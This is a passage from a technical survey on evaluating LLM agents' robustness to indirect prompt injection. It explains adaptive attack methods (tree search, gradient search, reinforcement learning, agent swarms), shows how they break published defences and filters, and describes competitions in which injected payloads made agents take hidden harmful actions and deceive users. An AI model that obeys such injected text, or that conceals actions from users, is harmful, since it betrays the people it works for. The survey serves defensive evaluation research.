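**Exposure.** AgentDojo puts the payload where the agent will almost certainly read it, so its success rates don't account for the difficulty of getting the agent to read it. If an agent opens only one in ten of an attacker's emails, a 5% success rate in the test corresponds to 0.5% per email sent. The amount of text the attacker controls also matters. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack environment, which Debenedetti and colleagues think may be because attackers there control much of what the tools return.

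The payload's location can reverse a comparison between models. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models identical payloads, placed either in a tool's output or in the description of what the tool is for. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash 8.8% of the time in tool outputs and 74.6% of the time in descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two locations. For most models, though, testing only tool outputs came close to finding the worse of the two rates, underestimating it by a median of 1.4 percentage points. The two locations also imply different attackers, since a stranger who sends an email usually can't rewrite a tool's description.

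**What the attacker sees.** Hofer and colleagues' attacking program received the agent's full response and its tool calls after each attempt. Someone who emails a stranger's agent normally sees neither. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) let their program see only whether the attack worked and, in their main experiments, whether the agent had also finished the user's task. They acknowledge that an attacker would know whether the task was finished mainly when practising on their own copy of the system. When the attacker sees more, a failed attack is stronger evidence that the agent is robust, but a successful one is weaker evidence of what an outsider could do.

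Wrong information about the target also makes an attack less likely to succeed, while correct information helps only slightly. A payload that addressed GPT-4o and its user by the correct names succeeded 47.7% of the time, compared with 45.8% for one that named neither. Getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%.

AgentDojo counts an attack as successful when it achieves the attacker's goal, even if the user finds out. For example, if the agent sends out a security code and then tells the user, the attack still counts, although the user now has a chance to change the password. A large public competition in 2026 required the attack to stay hidden as well as achieve its goal. Adding this requirement can only lower the success rate, but the attacks that still count are more serious.

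**The kind of goal.** Most of the goals described so far involve an action, such as sending an email or booking a hotel. An attacker may instead want to change only the agent's answer, for example by planting text in a hotel listing so that the agent recommends that hotel. A checker that looks for changes in the environment would miss this. Some defences also look better when every attacker goal in the test requires an action. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence in which the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads anything untrusted. It lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only require reading while the attacker's goals require writing. It would not stop the hotel listing attack, which requires no writing by the agent's tools.

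A product's safeguards can lower the attack success rate, as the earlier figures from Anthropic showed, but testers don't always control whether they are on. Chen and colleagues reached Claude 3.5 Sonnet through OpenRouter, an intermediary that added a filter from Amazon. Their attacks succeeded 12.6% of the time, and they think the filter probably explains part of the model's resistance. The result therefore describes the model and filter together, although the results table lists it under the model's name.

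### Utility under attack

Researchers define "utility under attack" in different ways. The table lists the four possible results of a run and two definitions of the term.

| Attacker's goal | User's task | Successful attack? | Utility, Chen and colleagues | Utility, Debenedetti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | Completed | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Reached | Not completed | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Not reached | Completed | No | 1 | 1 |
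| Not reached | Not completed | No | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues make many attempts on each pair of a user task and an attacker's goal. They score the pair 1 if any attempt achieved both, and 0 if attacks succeeded only when the user's task failed. If no attack succeeded, the score depends on whether the agent completed the user's task.

The definitions of utility under attack differ when the agent does both the user's task and the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues don't count the user's task as completed if the attack had side effects. Chen and colleagues do count it, because they want to identify attacks that the user might never notice. High utility under their definition can therefore mean that attacks are succeeding without the user noticing. They report 98.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under attack, compared with 75.0% without an attack, and attribute the increase to training their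 attack program to leave the user's task intact. The agent may also have scored higher because up to 260 attempts per pair gave it many more chances to finish the task.

An agent that stops at anything suspicious ends up in the last row of the table. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' results for GPT-4o, for example, a detector that aborts the run when it flags a possible injection cut the attack success rate from 57.7% to 8.0%, but also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 83.0% to 41.5%. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that existing benchmarks are often too simple to expose such defences, because few of their tasks require the agent to act on what its tools return.

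An agent can also appear secure because it is incompetent. Hofer and colleagues suspect that one small model, Gemma3-4B, resisted some attacks because it struggled with complicated tool use. A partial check, from AgentDojo, is to give the agent the attacker's goal openly, as a user task. If the agent fails even then, its failure to carry out that goal under attack is weak evidence of resistance.

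An agent that asks questions is harder to score. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, but AgentDojo has no simulated user to answer, so the run ends with neither the user's task nor the attacker's completed. In real use, someone would reply and the agent would carry on, so the test may underestimate both how useful the agent is and how often an attack would eventually succeed. But the question might also alert the user to the attack, and Chen and colleagues suggest that training models to ask before sensitive actions could be an effective defence.

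### Separating the outcome from awareness

When an attack fails, the agent may have recognised it or simply carried on with its work. To help distinguish these cases, *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each run up to three scores: outcome safety (whether harm was prevented), security awareness (whether the agent identified the attack and responded suitably) and task utility. The benchmark has 496 tasks, including 181 indirect injections. Each task runs in an isolated container with working tools and a log of changes to files and network connections. Claude Opus 4.6 then reads the record and assigns the scores using written criteria for each task.

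Outcome safety and awareness scores often diverge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 out of 100 for outcome safety with each of three injection templates, but only 13 to 22 for awareness. Li and colleagues call this "silent obedience" and argue that such an agent is safe by accident and likely to fail against new attacks. Their data partly supports this. When the payload appeared without ordinary content around it, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of unsafe outcomes under the "important message" template rose from 4.4% to 16.0%. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the highest awareness of all twelve models under the other two templates, had the highest rate of unsafe outcomes under the "important message" template, 39.2%. Its awareness score also fell, from about 62 to 36.5. Recognising one attack therefore did not reliably predict whether a model would recognise or resist a differently worded one.

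The separate scores are more informative than the total that Li and colleagues calculate from them. For indirect injection, outcome safety makes up 60% of the total and the other two scores 20% each. An agent that did nothing would presumably get full marks for safety and none for the rest, for a total of 60. GLM-4.7-Flash completed about 80% of the user tasks under the "important message" template but got a total of 58.3.

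Another weakness is that the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the models tested, and it came first by 14 points. Li and colleagues chose it after a small pilot in which its verdicts were the most stable and the closest to human ones. They also found that scores varied little when they repeated the benchmark with two other models, but consistent scores don't rule out a biased judge. Scoring the same runs with a judge from another developer would show whether the lead depends on the choice of judge.

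The software around the model had a similarly large effect. Averaged over four kinds of attack, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 in one agent framework and 43.8 in another, with the same tasks and judge. Li and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the second framework's stricter tool permissions, which caused more runs to end early.

A model that had learned AgentDojo's invented names and addresses might recognise the test rather than the attack, and so be more careful there than in a real inbox. Direct evidence of this is hard to find for injection tests, and neither AgentDojo nor AgentCanary measures it. A tester could run the same attacks in the standard environment and in a copy with new names, data and layout. If the attacks succeeded more often in the copy, familiarity with the benchmark would be a likely explanation.

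## Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

The test of Claude Opus 4.7 ended after all seven fixed templates failed, but a real attacker could have written another. An adaptive attacker tries a payload, sees what the agent does, and uses that to choose the next one. On the same tasks, adaptive attackers often have a success rate many times that of fixed payloads.

### How each attacker searches

In the notation used earlier, an attacker searches for a payload x that makes V(s, u, d ⊕ x) = 1. Search methods differ in how they pick the next x to try and in how much knowledge of the target they require. A white-box attacker can compute with the model's weights, while a black-box attacker can only send input and observe output, usually just text and tool calls.

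The simplest method, used in static benchmarks, is to try each payload from a fixed set once in each scenario. This finds only the weaknesses that existing payloads exploit.

Best-of-N sampling makes N attempts, with the same payload or with independently written variants, and counts the scenario as broken if any attempt works. NIST tried attacks with five different goals 25 times each on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. With a 57% chance on every try, nearly every attack would have succeeded within 25 tries. The actual rate of 80% suggests that repetition helps only when a payload has some chance of working, and that the attacker otherwise needs a different one.

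Tree search uses a language model to write attacks and revise them based on how the target responds. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 to write three initial attacks and a smaller model to score the target's response to each from 1 to 10. The program keeps up to eight of the best attacks, asks GPT-5 for three revisions of each, and repeats this up to five levels deep. Because GPT-5 sees the score, the target's reply and its tool calls, it can abandon an approach that the target ignored and develop one that nearly worked.

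Gradient search requires the target's weights θ. The attacker chooses a reply y that would signal success, such as the agent announcing that it will delete the files, and looks for the payload that makes this reply most likely:

max over x of P_θ(y | s, u, d ⊕ x)

For each token in the payload, the gradient estimates which replacements would raise this probability. The program tests a batch of replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. Hofer and colleagues optimised 30 tokens placed around a plainly worded goal. They tested 256 candidates at each of 800 steps, or about 205,000 in a run. The resulting text mostly looks like gibberish.

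Reinforcement learning does most of its work before the attack. It adjusts the weights φ of the attacking model so that the payloads it writes succeed more often:

max over φ of E[V(s, u, d ⊕ x)], with x drawn from the attacking model

Training the attacker requires only a record of whether each attempt worked, but it takes a great many attempts. If they all fail, every reward is zero and the attacker has nothing to learn from, which is a reason to begin with weak targets. *Climbing the Hill*, an attacker of this type, trains against a series of increasingly robust models. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that this training would take at least 78 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). OpenAI trains its attacker, GPT-Red, alongside defending models that earn rewards for resisting it.

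*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest method, in which eight teams of two agents attack each scenario in parallel. Each team starts from a strategy described in ordinary language, usually one that worked in earlier runs. Its agents post notes on a shared whiteboard, read summaries of the other teams' notes and look up the best payloads so far. Each agent has 20 attempts, so there are at most 320 attempts per scenario.

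| Method | What the attacker needs | Example of a budget |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | A place to put the payload | One attempt per payload and scenario |
| Best-of-N | Knowledge of whether each attempt worked | 25 attempts (NIST) |
| Tree search | The target's replies, an attacking model and a judge | About 0.6 GPU-hours per search (Hofer and colleagues) |
| Gradient search | The target's weights | About 1.5 GPU-hours per search (Hofer and colleagues) |
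| Reinforcement learning | A success signal over many practice attempts | At least 78 GPU-hours of training (Damianakis and Psounis) |
| Teams of agents | The target's replies, a score and several capable agents | 320 attempts per scenario (Kurakin and colleagues) |

Shade, from the security company Gray Swan, is a commercial example of an adaptive attacker. Gray Swan's *Close the AI Attack Surface* describes autonomous campaigns that adapt, escalate and chain techniques, which would fit several of the methods above. The number of attempts Shade is allowed varies with the test. According to the reference page *Gray Swan*, the limit was 200 in the coding tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The company also sells Cygnal, a filter that blocks the kinds of attack Shade finds, so it profits both from finding weaknesses and from protecting against them.

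### Twelve defences, attacked again

An early demonstration of the effect of adaptation came in January 2025, when new attacks raised the success rate against the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. The red-teamers wrote these attacks using a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks and measured them on other office tasks they had held back, so the 81% doesn't come from fitting a payload to one request. The same attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack environments, though the red-teamers hadn't designed them for those.

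NIST had attacked one model, whereas Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* and bypassed each one in more than half of their attempts. The best-known such study is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences, some against injection and some against jailbreaks. In the original evaluations, most of these defences had kept attack success rates near zero, against either fixed payloads or generic search programs with small budgets.

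The researchers followed each defence's original evaluation and used the attack they thought most likely to work: gradient search, reinforcement learning, a search program that mutates payloads, or human red-teaming. They set no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They checked successful attacks by hand. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

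Some of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. The adaptive search also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters that inspect text for attacks, and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. In the filter tests, the attacking program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a product would not normally reveal.

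Attacks on MELON, another of the twelve, succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked as well as adapting to the target's behaviour. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool outputs rather than the user, so MELON flags it. The attacking program succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this method, because some payloads happened to work only in the first run. When the researchers gave the program a description of MELON, it soon found payloads designed to behave differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

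Human attackers did even better. More than 500 people in an online competition together broke every scenario in a selected set, while the search program broke 69% of them. This compares several hundred people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person was the better attacker. People may also no longer have the advantage. The Indie Feed's *AI Security* (2026) quotes Gray Swan's Zico Kolter as saying that Shade is now "quite a bit better" than humans at breaking models.

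The twelve results show that a near-zero attack success rate against fixed payloads was almost no evidence of how these defences would hold up against a determined attacker. They don't prove that another defence would fail, and they can't be used to rank the twelve, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. Nasr and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion about testing in general, which is that the best support a defence can get from testing is that testers tried hard to break it and failed.

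### Real injections, revised up to 64 times

Researchers write most benchmark payloads, which may differ from those of real attackers. For *BrowseSafe++* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues at Perplexity and two universities instead collected injections that a browser agent had encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept the injections unchanged and rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy. The benchmark has 38,675 attacked pages, 32,187 of them with injections found this way, and a clean copy of each page for comparison.

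The adaptive test covered 1,024 sampled tasks and seven models, with up to 64 attempts per task and model. The first attempt uses the original injection. If it fails, the program identifies which parts of the attacker's goal the agent didn't carry out, and a critic model reads the record of the run to work out why. A generator then changes the injection's wording, formatting or position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The program resets the environment before each attempt. It also keeps an archive of earlier payloads sorted by strategy, and returns to less-used strategies so that it doesn't use all its attempts on one idea.

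| Target | Original injection | Adapted, state-changing goals | Adapted, answer-only goals | Adapted, all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 7.90% | 40.57% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 28.52% | 81.43% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 59.45% | 86.00% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 83.51% | 96.86% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 82.13% | 98.00% | 93.55% |
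| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 90.03% | 96.86% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 91.41% | 97.00% | 95.41% |

A buyer who relied on the original injections would have misjudged both the size of the risk and which model was more vulnerable. Those injections worked more than three times as often against Sonnet 5 as against Kimi K2, but after adaptation Kimi K2 was about three times as vulnerable as Sonnet 5.

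The rise from 0.49% to 65.23% for GPT-5.5 is less alarming when the results are split by goal. Answer-only goals, like the planted hotel recommendation described earlier, change only what the agent tells the user, while state-changing goals require an action. The percentages are consistent with about 700 answer-only tasks and 290 state-changing ones, so the overall rate mostly measures attacks on answers. For Sonnet 5, attacks that required an action succeeded on about one task in 13, compared with about one in three overall.

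Attacks that alter answers can still do damage, but the user may notice a strange answer before acting on it. Attacks on GPT-5.5 still achieve state-changing goals more than a quarter of the time, which is high. The split gives little reason for reassurance about the other five models, since their lowest rate is 59.45%.

The comparison between original and adapted injections allows one attempt with the original text but up to 64 with revised text, so some of the increase in attack success could come from repetition alone. Replaying the original injection 64 times would show how much. Repetition is unlikely to explain most of the increase for a model like Kimi K2, but it might matter for Sonnet 5.

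The scoring method matters too. In a separate test, models were given a text version of the page, and GPT-5.4 judged whether they had followed the original injections. By this measure, Sonnet 5 followed injections on at least 19.74% of pages, almost ten times its rate in the table, which was based on a fixed check of the answer or the environment. The samples and set-ups also differed, so the judge may not explain the whole gap. Models often followed injections that they could recognise. In nearly three quarters of the cases where any of 15 models followed an injection, the same model had flagged it as an attack when asked only to classify the page.

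### Teams of agents and harmless goals

Google DeepMind's agent teams had a harder starting point because, by the autumn of 2026, attacks from a large public competition reportedly succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues, who reported this figure, wanted to know whether prompt injection was solved or people had run out of ideas for attacks.

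They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal is an ordinary tool call unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the payload is meant to make the agent record blood pressure and heart rate readings. An attack succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool with essentially the right values, whereas some other benchmarks also count near misses.

Kurakin and colleagues use harmless goals mainly because a harmful goal tests two things at once. A model may refuse to send a security code to a stranger because the instruction came from an email, or only because sending codes to strangers looks dangerous. In the second case, the model would still follow an injected instruction that looked harmless. Using a harmless goal removes the second reason to refuse. They add that harmless steps can be harmful in combination. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting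 the originals are each routine, but together they amount to ransomware.

The argument is good for measuring obedience, but it makes the results a poor estimate of harm. A user may be quite satisfied with an agent that ignores dangerous instructions and occasionally records an unwanted heart rate. The strongest attacker was also particularly good at presenting the unwanted call as something the user's task depended on. An agent sometimes has to follow such instructions, as in the earlier example of the password code, so some of these successes may reflect reasonable guesses about what the task required.

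The results depended heavily on the attacker. The table gives the share of scenarios that attackers broke without seeing the target's reasoning, with a column for each model that ran the attacking agents.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 attempts | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
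| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by the Flash models, but it failed in a third of the scenarios against a stronger attacker with about twice the attempts. Giving the attacker a memory had an effect of similar size. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 66% of scenarios within 150 attempts when it used a fixed list of strategies, and in 95% when it started with an empty list and added each strategy that worked. A budget stated as attempts per scenario doesn't account for what the attacker learned in earlier scenarios.

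These results are for models, not products, because Google switched off its safety classifiers and other external protections for the Gemini models. In a smaller test with the protections on, the researchers used GLM-5.3 as the attacker with only 25 attempts and broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash. An existing open-source attacker broke 2. Six of 80 is far below 99%, but the attacker, the number of attempts and the scenarios also changed, so the difference can't be attributed to the protections alone.

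### Variety and access

An attacker that maximises its success rate has no reason to look for a second method once the first works. Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI to look for many methods. It uses a published taxonomy that divides 34 injection techniques, ranging from false claims of authority to instructions in another language, into 132 varieties. For each scenario, AutoPI tries a standard payload, writes one for every variety, and then revises the payloads that failed with help from a judge. It reports the success rate and coverage, which is the share of techniques that worked at least once.

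They compared AutoPI with other attackers on AgentDojo, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. They gave each attacker roughly the same amount of computing, including any training, rather than the same number of attempts. An attempt by one rival, PIMiner, used about 24 times as much computing as an attempt by AutoPI, so PIMiner got only 32 attempts per scenario while AutoPI got 529.

*Climbing the Hill* had the highest attack success rate, at 84.1%. AutoPI's broad search succeeded only 42.9% of the time, but its successes covered 31 of the 34 techniques, compared with 21 for *Climbing the Hill*. Almost all of *Climbing the Hill*'s successful payloads included a claim of authority. The coverage figures come from runs in which AutoPI's rivals had extra attempts. AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because it generates attacks from the same taxonomy that the researchers use to count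 them. To check for this, they compared equal numbers of successes, and AutoPI's lead shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4 for the best rival, PIMiner.

Coverage matters because a general search can overlook a weakness even with many attempts. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which a general adaptive attacker broke 40% of scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 attempts. An attacker limited to one technique, imitating the markers that separate turns in a conversation, broke 64%. The general attacker could also use that technique but did not use it enough.

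AutoPI's results on a more robust model are less informative. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the fixed payload broke 4 of 97 scenarios, two competing trained attacks broke 5 each, and AutoPI broke 6. The reported 20% to 50% advantage in success rate is therefore a difference of one or two scenarios. Qwen3.6-35B, which is much weaker than the leading models, wrote AutoPI's payloads. Given what happened when Google changed the attacking model, AutoPI's low success rate may be due as much to Qwen's weakness as to Haiku's robustness.

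More access to the target doesn't guarantee a better attack either. In June 2026, Hofer and colleagues compared black-box tree search with white-box gradient search on 80 AgentDojo cases. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, tree search succeeded 45.2% of the time and gradient search 24.1%, although gradient search could use the model's weights and took longer. Gradient search did about as well or slightly better when the researchers replaced the gradient's suggestions with random ones, so the gradient apparently provided very little useful information about which words would work.

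A white-box attacker can always ignore the weights and run the black-box search, so more access isn't itself a disadvantage. The comparison is between two specific attack programs, and the one with more access performed worse. A developer therefore can't treat a failed gradient attack as proof that attackers with less access would also fail.

Tree search succeeded in only about 5% of runs against GPT-5. But its universal version, which writes one payload for many tasks, had its successes spread across different cases, and over four separate searches it broke 30% of the cases at least once. The universal version's success rate against GPT-5 also depended on the attacking model, at 4.7% when GPT-5 wrote the payloads and 0.4% when GPT-5-mini did.

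### Why a measured rate is a lower bound

Suppose r(A, B) is the success rate of attacker A with budget B on some set of scenarios, and r*(B) is the rate of the best possible attacker with the same access and budget. Then

r(A, B) ≤ r*(B)

and a test measures only the left side. Gemini 4 Argon's 0%, 13% and 34% are all correct measurements, and none of them sets a limit on what the next attacker could reach. The inequality assumes that the checker doesn't count failures as successes, and a small sample adds error in both directions. Subject to that, a low rate is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the attacker was a good one.

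Two products can therefore be compared only under the same attacker and budget. If one company reports 2% after 10 attempts by its own attacker and another reports 8% after 200 attempts by a different one, the second product may well be the more robust. Even an identical attacker can favour one side. Google's agent teams started with strategies that had worked against an older Gemini model, which might have made them better at attacking Gemini than at attacking its competitors. (The three competing open models did so badly that it hardly mattered.)

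The budget also needs a unit, such as attempts or computation. Limiting attempts favours attackers that do a lot of computation before each one, such as PIMiner, while limiting computation favours those that make many quick guesses. Attempts are the natural unit if the attacker has to send each payload to a victim, who may notice. If the attacker can practise in private, computation is the better measure.

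### Do real attackers get to practise?

Developers can reply that these tests give attackers too many advantages. A stranger who emails someone's agent doesn't know what the user has asked it to do, can't read a record of what it did, and won't get 320 attempts at the same inbox. Damianakis and Psounis accept much of this. They call their threat model "deliberately permissive" and say their figures don't estimate the risk in real use, where attackers rarely know the details of the target and each failed attempt could get them caught. They chose this model because it exposes the weaknesses that remain once simple attacks stop working.

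If the reply is right, the success rate from such a test might be higher than real attackers achieve, because the best attacker with that access could do better than anyone without it. How far the reply holds depends on whether real attackers can practise on something close to the target.

Attacks developed on one model do not transfer reliably to others. Hofer and colleagues found that gradient-search payloads that worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded about 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Payloads in ordinary language may transfer better. The summary of a talk by Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that 15% to 50% of the attacks from a public competition transferred between models. Google reports rates below 1% for recent models, which suggests that even this route has become much harder.

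For a widely sold product, though, the attacker can practice on the same model the victim uses. Anyone can subscribe to the same browser agent or email assistant, fill a test account with invented messages and attack it as often as they like. The test account normally has the same safeguards as the victim's. The attacker can see which tools the agent used and whether it sent the message, and no victim sees the failed attempts. Attempts can also take little compute. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that 529 attempts against an open model take about five minutes of GPU time.

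The test account can't reproduce the victim's request or the rest of the victim's inbox. The NIST test suggests that this may not hinder the attacker much, since its attacks also worked on office tasks that the red-teamers had held back and in three other environments. Results were more mixed for Hofer and colleagues' universal payloads, which were written without knowing the user's task. On Qwen3-4B, they worked nearly as well in the travel environment, which the search had never used, as in the familiar ones. On GPT-5, they worked for new combinations of tasks in the familiar environments but never in the travel environment. Practising on some inboxes and then attacking others is closer to trying new task combinations in a familiar environment than to entering a new one.

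Some of the advantages that tests give attackers are usually missing in real use. Users don't normally see a filter's confidence score, and many products hide the model's full reasoning. In Google's tests, attackers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash broke 8% of scenarios on Gemini 4 Argon when they could read its reasoning and none when they couldn't. A developer can also watch its own service for accounts that keep feeding an agent slightly different injections, and suspend them. This makes it riskier for attackers to practice on a hosted product, but not on a model whose weights they can download.

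The reply is strongest for an agent that a company has built for itself, with private tools and instructions that outsiders can't buy. It is weak for a browser extension with millions of users, because an attacker can develop one payload in private and send it to all of them. The attacker may make only one attempt against each victim, but can practice beforehand, limited mainly by money and the developer's monitoring.

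A test can represent this attacker by separating practice from measurement. The tester gives the attacking program a large budget on one set of accounts and tasks, has it choose one payload, and then sends that payload once to each of many new accounts. NIST's held-back tasks were a simple version of this. The share of new accounts on which the payload works is more realistic than the share on which an attack works within 64 or 320 tailored attempts, though a better attacker would raise both.

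## Public red-teaming competitions and their benchmarks

Public competitions roughly separate practice from measurement. Hundreds of people spend weeks looking for payloads that work on a set of models, and the organisers later replay the successful ones against other models. Gray Swan has run two large competitions of this kind, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publish scores on the resulting benchmark. The scores depend heavily on which attacks the organisers kept, and that selection has changed between versions.

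### The 2025 competition

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) invited the public to attack 22 leading models in 44 simulated jobs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people, who competed for $171,800 in prizes. Over 60,000 attempts succeeded, and participants broke every model in every scenario. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

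Each agent had rules that participants tried to make it break. A medical clerk, for instance, could open only the current patient's record. Indirect injection had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct injection, and the combined rate was 12.7%. The combined rate is higher than the roughly 3% implied by 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, probably because Zou and colleagues divided by user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts.

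The researchers turned the successful attacks into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. They filtered the attacks with a stricter judge model, then sampled up to five for each pair of scenario and model, which gave 4,700. When they replayed these on 19 models, one attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. Ten attacks per scenario broke nearly all of them on most models. Anthropic stopped reporting ART results in 2026, after its models came close to a perfect score.

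### An attack that has to stay hidden

The next competition tested only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which participants attacked 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved tool use, 15 coding and 8 an agent operating a screen.

Participants chose a scenario and a model, whose name the website hid. They then saw the conversation so far, with a gap for their payload in one piece of outside content, and the exact action the payload had to make the agent take. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails and the gap is in the body of a marketing email. The payload has to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Participants could try as many payloads as they liked, watch how the agent responded,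 and submit one for judging once it seemed to work.

In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. Concealment was always one of them, so the reply could not reveal the injection or the harmful action. Some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false explanation. The organisers added these criteria because most users read only the final reply, not the long record of tool calls. Seven scenarios used only the program, which cannot judge concealment.

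After the organisers removed duplicates, 464 participants had made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. As in 2025, the overall rate depends on which attempts are counted. Participants submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded.

The concealment rule also made the gap between the models look larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the judge that checked the reply, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the harmful actions passed that judge, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus by the published rates, but only about eight times as vulnerable when every harmful action is counted.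 Opus refused the action more often and, when it did take it, was more likely to tell the user.

The competition tested models under conditions that differ from normal use. The organisers asked developers to turn off external filters, and they disabled extended reasoning on every model except Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues describe the attack success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack, because real attackers rarely see the user's conversation or know the agent's tools. However, the rates average over every attempt, including beginners' first drafts, so they are not an upper bound on what skilled attackers with the same information could achieve.

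### Strong attacks transfer to weaker models

After the competition, the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had broken robust models often worked on other models too. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken vulnerable models rarely worked on robust ones. None of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

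Dziemian and colleagues infer that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a general weakness in how models follow instructions, whereas simpler tricks are enough for weaker models. Zou and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2025. But the scenarios may explain part of the difference. The 44 successful attacks on Opus 4.5 came from only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and those 13 may have been the easiest to attack on every model. A fairer test would compare attacks that broke robust models with attacks that broke vulnerable ones in the same scenario. Participants could also adapt a payload that worked on one model for use on another, which would make transfer look more common than it is for attacks written independently.

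Whatever the cause, an attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses would do best to develop attacks on a robust one. With this in mind, the organisers published 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model, and gave the full collection only to UK AISI and its US counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### From a competition to a benchmark

Turning a competition into a benchmark takes four steps, and each one affects the scores.

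1. **Collect the successes.** The organisers keep only attacks that the judges accepted, so the pool contains more attacks on models that were easy to break. In the set of 2,679, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the source of 344 attacks and Opus 4.5 of 44.
2. **Remove duplicates.** In the 2026 competition, this step removed exact copies used on the same model and scenario. Near copies stayed in. One family of 63 almost identical attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A model that has learned to ignore this trick can resist all 63, so the number of attacks overstates their variety.
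3. **Select attacks.** For the set of 2,679, the researchers took up to nine attacks per pair of model and scenario. Later versions kept attacks that worked on many models. This removes those that exploit a quirk of one model, although a real attacker would happily use them. It also makes the score depend on which models the organisers used to measure transfer.
4. **Replay the attacks on new models.** As in any static benchmark, nobody revises a payload that fails. A new model faces only attacks written for other models, while a model from the competition also faces attacks that people wrote for it.

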